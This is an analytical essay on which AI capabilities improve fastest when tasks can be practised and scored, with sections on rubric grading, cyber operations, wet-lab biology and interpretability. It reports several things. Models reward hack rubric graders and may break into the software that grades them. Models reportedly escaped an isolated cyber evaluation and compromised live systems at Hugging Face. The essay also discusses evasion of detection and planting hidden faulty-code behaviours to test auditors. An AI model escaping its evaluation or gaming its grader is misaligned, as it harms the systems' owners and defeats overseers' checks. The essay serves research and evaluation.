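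A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose the quality of early attempts has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 94% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in the scores. If almost every attempt later satisfies the rubric, and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 points, quality accounts for only 14%. The rest is grader error, so training mostly rewards whatever happens to make the grader score too high.

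*New Frontier of AI*, a Scale AI conference talk, presents one remedy, a system that compares the model's answers with each other during training and adds rubric criteria that distinguish them. These changing rubrics worked better than fixed ones written by people. They also reduced reward hacking when scores were already high, which is where a fixed rubric would be weakest, judging by the arithmetic.

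A model can still exploit a rubric. It can learn to satisfy the wording of each item, for example by stating that it has checked a figure when it has not, and the meaningless strings that fooled AI judges in *Checking the Checkers* could also fool a judge that uses a rubric. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, and one supplier said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

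Recent gains on loosely defined work vary widely. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test that another AI model grades, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, against 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adjusts these scores for answer length, presumably because longer answers would otherwise have an advantage. Progress has been much faster on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs. Scale AI found that agents could do about 2.5% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 17.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% two months after that, according to Vonk. Freelance jobs may contain many parts that a program can check, such as whether a file opens, but this is still a large gain on work that mostly lacks an answer key.

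### Tasks that only look impossible to grade

A task may also seem ungradable only because current models are too weak to make a good attempt. Suppose a developer asks an early model to reproduce a published experiment, and none of its programs run. Experts could write a detailed rubric, but it would seem useless because every attempt would score close to zero. Once a better model gets some parts right, its attempts will earn different scores on the same rubric, and training can begin.

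People who build environments see something similar on a smaller scale. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks the model never solves, because it can learn them after training on the others.

This kind of progress is easy to miss if you count only completed tasks. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes them all. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The figures below are from Steel.dev.

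| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |

From MiniMax M3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the partial score rises by 19 points but completed tasks rise by fewer than four. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the partial score rises by about 14 points and completed tasks by 11. Someone who needed finished work would have noticed little difference between the first two models but a large one between the last two.

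This argument applies only where someone can say in advance what a good result contains. A grader can compare an answer with the result of a published experiment, or check whether an expense claim reached the right office. There is no list of requirements for choosing which experiment is worth doing, and better attempts will not produce one if experts disagree about which choice was good.

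## Cyber operations: which parts can be practised

The grindability hypothesis seems to predict slow progress in cyber operations, the work of breaking into computer systems and acting inside them, because an attack on a company can't be repeated under the same conditions. After the first attempt, the company's staff repair the weakness, block the intruder and watch more closely. A copied website, by contrast, stays the same until its developer changes it.

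### Two opposite predictions

The case for slow progress is an inference from the definition of grindability, though researchers have published parts of it. Every organization runs its own mix of software, settings and security products, so what works at one may fail at another. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on strengthening networks against attack, notes that network-defending agents trained only by reinforcement learning are hard to move between environments, and that the broad knowledge of language models helps with this problem.

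Defenders also react, and some defences target weaknesses specific to AI attackers. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that one such defence succeeded 90% of the time in tests. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a critical gap in research on how AI attackers perform against countermeasures that respond to them.

Detection can end an attempt early, which makes trial and error much less useful. Suppose each thing a model tries gets it past an obstacle with probability s. When a try fails, defenders notice with probability d and shut the model out. The chance of getting past the obstacle before that happens is

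$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}$$

Suppose a model retries each obstacle until it gets through, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt has probability d of being detected, which ends the operation. If nobody is watching, d is zero and the model eventually gets through. If s and d are both 5%, it gets past one obstacle about 51% of the time and past five in a row only 3.5% of the time. Cutting d to 1% raises the chance of getting past all five to 42%. Practice where nobody is watching doesn't teach a model to avoid detection, because an attempt that sets off a hundred alarms scores as well as a quiet one.

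Finally, nobody can reset a live organization between attempts. If twenty companies each let a developer run back-to-back month-long exercises for a year, that would make 240 attempts, or fifteen groups of sixteen. By the last exercise, the staff at each company would have seen eleven earlier attacks.

Carter Musheno takes the opposite view in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Musheno argues that cyber threats are arriving sooner than others because whole operations take place online and because AI development favours skills that are easy to validate. Models train heavily on code and can work directly with software repositories, command lines and networks. Progress in biology, by contrast, usually depends on materials and laboratories.

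Both predictions assume that ease of practice matters. They disagree about whether cyber work is easy to practise, and the answer depends on which part of it one has in mind. Holden Karnofsky drew one such line in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which lists AI that greatly improves a state's cyber operations separately from AI that greatly speeds up the discovery or use of new software flaws. For the purposes of practice, four parts are worth separating:

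| Part of cyber work | Starting again | Scoring | Main limit on practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Restart the program | Automatic, with some errors | Supply of suitable flaws |
| Contained exercises with a known goal | Restore a small system | Automatic | Writing new exercises |
| Simulated company networks | Restore the whole network | Automatic | Building networks, and hours per attempt |
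| Sustained operations against defended organizations | Impossible | Slow and incomplete | Access, time and defenders who learn |

### Finding flaws in software

A developer can run a program on its own computers, restart it after a crash and copy it as many times as it likes. Xiaomi trains its models to reproduce known software flaws. The agent receives a software project and a description of a bug, and must construct an input that triggers the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* calls this task well suited to reinforcement learning at scale because OSS-Fuzz, a public testing project, supplies tens of thousands of cases that people have confirmed, more than are available for any other security task.

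A crash does not prove that the model found the right bug, because a complex program may crash in dozens of ways. One existing check runs the model's input on the program before and after the bug was repaired, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes. But this check rejects correct answers if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result.

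Cheating is a particular risk here, because a model that is learning to break into software may also break into the software that grades it. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which covers practice at both reproducing and exploiting flaws, describes a system that guards against this by giving separate permissions to the part where the model works, the part that runs the target and the part that keeps score.

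Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, worked with OpenAI to compare two of OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for short single-skill tasks, longer scenarios, and current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws.

| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
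| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

On the real products, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the older model. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. The difficulty levels Irregular assigned in advance did not predict the results well. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, although neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

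Similar progress is visible outside the laboratory. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the operating system's core in one month. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that he credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

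### Exercises with a known goal

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A computer can check whether the model has found the right flag and restore the system to its original state. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used such exercises for years. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

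The Institute also estimated time horizons for cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon was the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

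| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, cyber, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AI Security Institute, cyber, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Cyber skills of this kind were improving nearly as fast as software engineering, and then two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the February trend. It is hard to tell how much better, because the Institute's longest task takes a person 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The Institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

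This progress may not come mainly from practising cyber tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. That would be only weak evidence against the premise that gains stay close to what a model practised, because finding a weakness in a program is similar to finding an ordinary bug, and companies such as Xiaomi also train directly on cyber tasks.

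### Simulated company networks

Real attacks involve dozens of connected steps across many machines. To test models on attacks like these, the Institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Results reported | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
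|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

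Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network in which the AI Security Institute deliberately left a route open. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

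The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

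The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model extra access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. All twelve runs succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and all twelve were on the same network.

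The absence of defenders matters especially because these models do better the longer they keep trying. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the Institute's paper on its first two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that multiplying the computing power used during an attempt by a given factor brought a similar gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. When there is no penalty for setting off alarms, a model can use that computing power to try again. This is the case where d is zero in the formula above.

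Developers could in principle train models on networks like these, since a computer can restore the network and check how far the model got. But attempts are expensive. At $168 per attempt, the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning would buy about 15,500 attempts, fewer than Xiaomi used in a single training step. Each network is also useful only for a short time. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded, so if only finishing counted, neither model could learn from its attempts, because they would all get the same score. Scoring each step would help GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra would need a harder network.

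An organization can also copy its own systems for this purpose. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks having models look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its research platform. The models found several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Practising on a copy removes much of the problem that real targets differ, but mainly for defenders, because outside attackers rarely know enough about a company's network to copy it accurately.

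### Operations against live defenders

Few tests include defences that respond to an attack. The consulting firm Booz Allen had models attack a defended network and scored them from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from the models' own accounts. Only Claude Mythos got to the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A developer could also use logs like these to penalise models for setting off alarms, and so score stealth automatically.

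Developers could simulate the defenders too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents defend simulated networks against an AI attacker for up to an hour. In one arrangement, each machine has its own defender, so the larger network has 30. If each defender costs as much to run as the attacker, every attempt costs 31 times as much as one on an undefended network. Attackers and defenders could also train against each other, as AlphaZero trained against itself at Go, though an attacker might then learn to beat AI defenders whose habits differ from those of people.

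The best direct evidence that this part lags comes from Irregular's short tasks. The score for evasion, the skill most relevant to staying undetected, had by far the most room to improve but rose by only one point between the two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks were in evasion. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the set of tasks is small, and developers may have avoided training this skill because it is dangerous.

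In 2026, models also broke into live organizations without having practised on them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated cyber evaluation and compromised working systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS recounts that they exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained further permissions and moved between systems. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models used basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Skill from contained practice therefore carries over to real targets, at least where the defences have an obvious gap. These cases do not show how often a model would get past alert staff.

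Criminals have been slower to benefit. In September 2026, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

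These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and said the AI tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The activity was also noisy, and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might focus more on stealth.

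We would expect noisy attacks from systems that had practised mostly where nobody was watching. But there are simpler explanations, since an attacker who can get in through an old weakness doesn't need a new one, and the criminals mostly weren't using the strongest models. Although the NCSC's account is good evidence of how people were using AI in late 2026, it is weak evidence of AI's limits.

### How much of the prediction survives

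The forecast of slow progress was wrong for cyber operations in general. CSIS was closer to the truth, for reasons that fit the hypothesis. Models can practise most of the component skills on computers that a developer controls, and a program can check the results. The error was to treat the whole field as if it consisted of attacks on live organizations.

For operations against active defenders, the prediction is still plausible but mostly untested. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets. One way a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is by being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. These findings can both be right, because attacking a securely configured but unmonitored network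 is different from attacking a product with very few flaws. Neither tests a model against defenders who respond to the attack.

The hypothesis would be hard to test if the line between what can and can't be practised moved each time a model succeeded, from planted routes to hardened networks and then to live defenders, so it needs a prediction made in advance. The Institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If the hypothesis is right, models should improve more slowly on these than they did on the undefended ranges, where they went from the first success on a weak network to reliable success on a hardened one in about eight months. Improvement should then speed up once developers can run large amounts of practice against realistic AI defenders.

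## Wet-lab biology: slow, costly and noisy feedback

In a wet lab, people or robots do physical experiments. Each attempt uses up its materials, takes hours or weeks, and may give a different result when repeated. Nobody can repeatedly restore a dish of cells to the same starting state, as a developer can with a simulated company network. If the grindability hypothesis is right, AI should improve slowly at this work and faster at the parts of biology that run on a computer.

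### Why experiments are hard to learn from

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the cost of a single biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. An experiment also takes hours at best and often days. They suggest scoring each step instead of waiting for the final result, but that requires someone who knows what a correct step looks like.

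The other problems show up clearly in a project that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the model searched for a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture of cell contents, without living cells. ("Titer" is the amount of protein per litre.)

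**Reset.** A fresh sample is never quite the same as the last, because batches of ingredients differ and conditions drift. Incubations planned for 20 hours sometimes ran to 30 because the laboratory was busy. From the fourth round on, the team gave GPT-5 the batch numbers and actual incubation times so it could allow for these differences.

**Noise.** At first, copies of the same mixture on the same plate gave amounts of protein that varied by more than 40%, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The team changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical figure fell to 17%. If the variation is v and two mixtures truly differ by a fraction d, the gap between their averages reaches twice its standard error when each mixture has about

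$$n = 8\left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^2$$

copies. To detect a 10% difference, that means 128 copies of each mixture at the original noise level and 23 at the improved one. The project ran four copies of each, enough to detect differences of about 24%.

Students usually learn some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells, in person from a mentor. Pretraining text contains little of this knowledge, and a program can't easily score these skills.

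Some lab measurements stand in for the result that matters, and they can mislead. Two of the project's best mixtures each produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes. In the tiny wells that the robots used for screening, one produced 0.29 grams and the other 0.72, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. A model scored only on the wells would get a much higher score for the second mixture, even though both do equally well in tubes. The gap between the measurement and the result that matters is much wider in medicine. A laboratory can show within days that a molecule sticks to its target, but finding out whether it helps patients takes years of trials, and most candidates fail.

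### Counting attempts for a one-week assay

An assay is a test that measures a biological effect, such as whether a compound slows cell growth. The table applies the earlier formula for usable attempts to an assay that takes a week for growth and half a day for setup and measurement. The $500 cost is towards the low end of Kourabi and Patel's range, and the 50 slots are an assumption about how many experiments a small laboratory could run at once.

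| | Maths problem | One-week cell assay |
|---|---|---|
| Budget B | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Period T | 30 days | 30 days |
| Cost per attempt c | $0.04 | $500 |
| Parallel slots k | 10,000 | 50 |
| Time per attempt t | 2 minutes | 7.5 days |
| Attempts the money buys, B/c | 5,000,000 | 400 |
| Attempts the time allows, kT/t | 216,000,000 | 200 |
| Usable attempts N | 5,000,000 | 200 |

The maths problem gets 25,000 times as many attempts as the assay. The assay's 200 attempts are enough for twelve groups of sixteen, but if each candidate needs four copies, they cover only 50 candidates. Doubling the number of slots would double the attempts, but the budget wouldn't cover more than that.

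Robots can greatly narrow this gap. In its last three rounds, which took two months, the Ginkgo project tested about 15,000 mixtures, or roughly 7,600 every 30 days. The ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about three cents at the price of the best earlier recipe, $1,676 per litre. That is close to the cost of one of R1-Zero's maths attempts, though it leaves out plates, machines and staff. The maths problem still gets about 650 times as many attempts as the robots managed, and this was an unusually convenient reaction with no living cells to grow.

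The formula also leaves out how often trainers can update a model using new results. R1-Zero's trainers did so 10,400 times, each time using fresh attempts. The one-week assay returns results only four times in 30 days, so it allows only four such updates, however much data a laboratory collects by running dishes in parallel.

### Biology on a computer

Searching a DNA database has none of these delays. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents did about 20,000 hours of work, which is more than two years of continuous work for a single agent, in roughly the time of one incubation at Ginkgo.

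The originality of the finding is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

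Either way, the agents had found a pattern in recorded DNA sequences. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, and finding out takes experiments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins through reasoning and code. The laboratory results below are from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Nanobodies are small antibody-like proteins.

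| Designs | Tested in a laboratory | Bound to the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins, for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

At least one design bound to each of the five targets. The lower two rows have much higher rates, at least partly because the models started from proteins that already worked. For the new proteins, GPT-6.2 relied on specialized models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a 19% success rate, but that figure comes from a separate experiment.

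These tests checked only binding. A protein can bind to its target without having any useful effect on a cell, and a useful effect on a cell may not help a patient.

Scores calculated by computer can improve much faster than laboratories can confirm them, because a developer can produce millions of them. On MotifBench, which tests whether a design has a required structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI's newest internal model then reached 43.7%, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but no laboratory had confirmed its advantage.

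A success rate of 10.9% would suit reinforcement learning well, because about 84% of groups of sixteen tests would contain both successes and failures. But 322 tests make only twenty groups of that size, which is far too few for training.

### Connecting models to robots

In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures each, and a program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed and incubated the reactions, and a machine measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then read the results and designed the next round.

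| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without examples or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It could read the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | It could use extra ingredients, many of which it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It got a computer, internet access and the best earlier paper, and staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
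| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | The team chose designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric |

The rounds add up to about 28,000 mixtures, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000. The protein's cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

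It is hard to tell how much of this GPT-5 achieved by learning from experiments, because performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model's tools, its reading and the materials all improved. Part of the saving was also outside GPT-5's control. Every reaction used fixed amounts of cell extract and DNA, which account for most of the cost, and both amounts were smaller than in the earlier recipe. By a rough calculation from the published figures, these smaller amounts explain more than four-fifths of the drop in cost per litre. The rest of the 40% came from the higher yield and cheaper reagents, which GPT-5's choices did affect. The comparison also uses the earlier recipe's published results rather than a new run in the same laboratory.

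The recipe did not work equally well for every protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, a standard test showed clear production of six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

The six rounds took six months, of which the six 20-hour incubations took only five days. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' programs, prepared and loaded the ingredients, tested solutions by hand and bought new supplies. Faster robots would help only if this work became faster too.

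In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticized and graded the designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low marks, so the model's judgement was not a clear substitute for the experiment either.

Smith and colleagues think an automated laboratory of this kind produces enough data for reinforcement learning. If each mixture counts as one attempt, 28,000 mixtures would fill about 55 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, or just over one step of Xiaomi's 2026 run. Each measurement gives a model more information than a right-or-wrong score, because it shows how much protein the mixture produced. This much data may be enough to teach a narrow skill, but it is very little for teaching experimental biology in general.

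In an earlier OpenAI project with the company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for copying DNA and then responded to the results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the method became 79 times as efficient. This is a large gain, but it comes from a single method, so it is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds.

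Several companies are trying to increase the supply of experiments. According to Kourabi and Patel, Periodic Labs is building a large physical laboratory to supply rewards for training an AI scientist, and Medra plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots that would sell data to AI developers. Kourabi and Patel also caution that people have worked on laboratory automation for decades, and that progress has tended to come from narrowing the task.

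Models have taken over some of the work that Ginkgo's staff did. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and its instruments. People still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged every result against the criteria. As long as a person has to score each attempt, adding robots will not produce much more scored practice.

### Can a model teach a novice?

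A model without robots can still advise a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this helps. Their trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks chosen for their relevance to misusing biology. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

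| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row compares four people with five, so it shows no meaningful difference. The difference in the second row falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in the third row meets it, but that row leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and it had more members reach each stage for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

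In an analysis chosen after seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit, but it makes a fivefold benefit from those models very unlikely.

The trial's planners expected far more people to finish than did, assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Respondents predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

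The results only partly fit the idea that unwritten hand skill is the main obstacle. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some of this skill is recorded, in video rather than text. The models helped participants much less with choosing DNA fragments, because the models often gave wrong sequences. A program can check a DNA sequence, so practice could fix this weakness without a laboratory.

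The trial also doesn't measure a model's own ability very directly. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. According to an article published by METR, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. The models evidently had much more knowledge than the novices managed to use.

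Measuring progress is slow and expensive here too. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The METR article recommends repeating such trials about twice a year, but no comparable hands-on trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared by December. So nobody can yet say whether models' help in the laboratory is improving more slowly than their mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts.

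### Making do with fewer experiments

A shortage of experiments matters less if models can learn from simulations, from text or from a handful of results.

Simulation can teach laboratory routine. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark, includes an automated biology laboratory in which a model chooses one operation at a time, checks camera views and recovers from faults within a limited budget. Each experiment starts from a numbered seed, so a developer could repeat it exactly. A model could practise avoiding contamination, or looking again before it retries a step that may have partly worked. But a simulator can reproduce only the biology its makers already understand, and research is mostly about biology they don't yet understand.

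An imperfect simulator can still raise the success rate of real experiments. Suppose 1% of protein designs bind to their target, and a simulator passes 80% of those that bind and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 designs, it passes 80 that bind and 495 that don't. Testing only these designs raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to about 14%. The gain shrinks if a developer also uses the simulator as the reward in training, because that encourages reward hacking. OpenAI describes computer-only tests of protein models as "often of limited value", since higher scores may not mean more useful proteins.

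Knowledge from text also helps models make some progress. Before GPT-5 saw the best earlier paper on cell-free protein production, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that paper used to cut costs. It could do this because chemists have written a great deal about how cells store and use energy. Text will help less where published results are scarce or contradict each other, which Kourabi and Patel say is common even on basic scientific questions.

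Evidence on whether models can learn from a few experimental results is mixed but improving. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) examines experiments in which scientists disable many genes to find the few that affect some process. A model picks a batch of genes, gets the results and picks the next batch. One earlier study found that language models chose about equally well with or without meaningful feedback, while another found that sufficiently capable models benefited a lot. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, models from several companies did better when they were given the results than when they were given only a list of the genes they had already tried.

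The paper's own system uses a language model for the early batches, then switches to a model built specifically for these experiments. This combination learned more from the results than language models did alone. So general knowledge is a good substitute for practice at the start, when there are few results to learn from, but a specialized model makes better use of the results as they accumulate.

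## Interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability is research into what computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Like biologists, interpretability researchers study a system whose inner workings nobody designed, since training produces the network. But the network is a file on a computer, so they can copy, alter and restore it as often as they like. If only the ease of running and repeating experiments mattered, AI systems should improve at interpretability about as fast as at mathematics.

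### Experiments on a file

According to *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whoever runs a network can see its simulated neurons, the connections between them, and which neurons activate when it answers a question. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. A researcher can record them all, change a few, and let the computation continue.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When researchers added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user planned to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced much of the drop to a single feature (a pattern of activations that tends to go with one idea), which they associated with refusing requests. This feature kept the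 model from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%.

Such experiments cost very little. Running 129 short questions through a model takes perhaps 13,000 tokens, or about a cent at $1 per million tokens. One run is enough, unlike in a wet lab, because the same text produces the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

It is harder to show that "refusal" describes well what the feature represents, because there are no known correct explanations to compare it with. The only complete description of a network is its full set of parameters, which predicts everything the network does but doesn't help a person understand it. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and people can disagree about which details matter.

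### Substitutes for an answer key

One substitute is to plant a behaviour and see whether an auditor can find it. A developer might train a model to write faulty code for one particular customer, then ask an AI agent what is wrong with the model. The developer knows the answer, so scoring is fairly easy.

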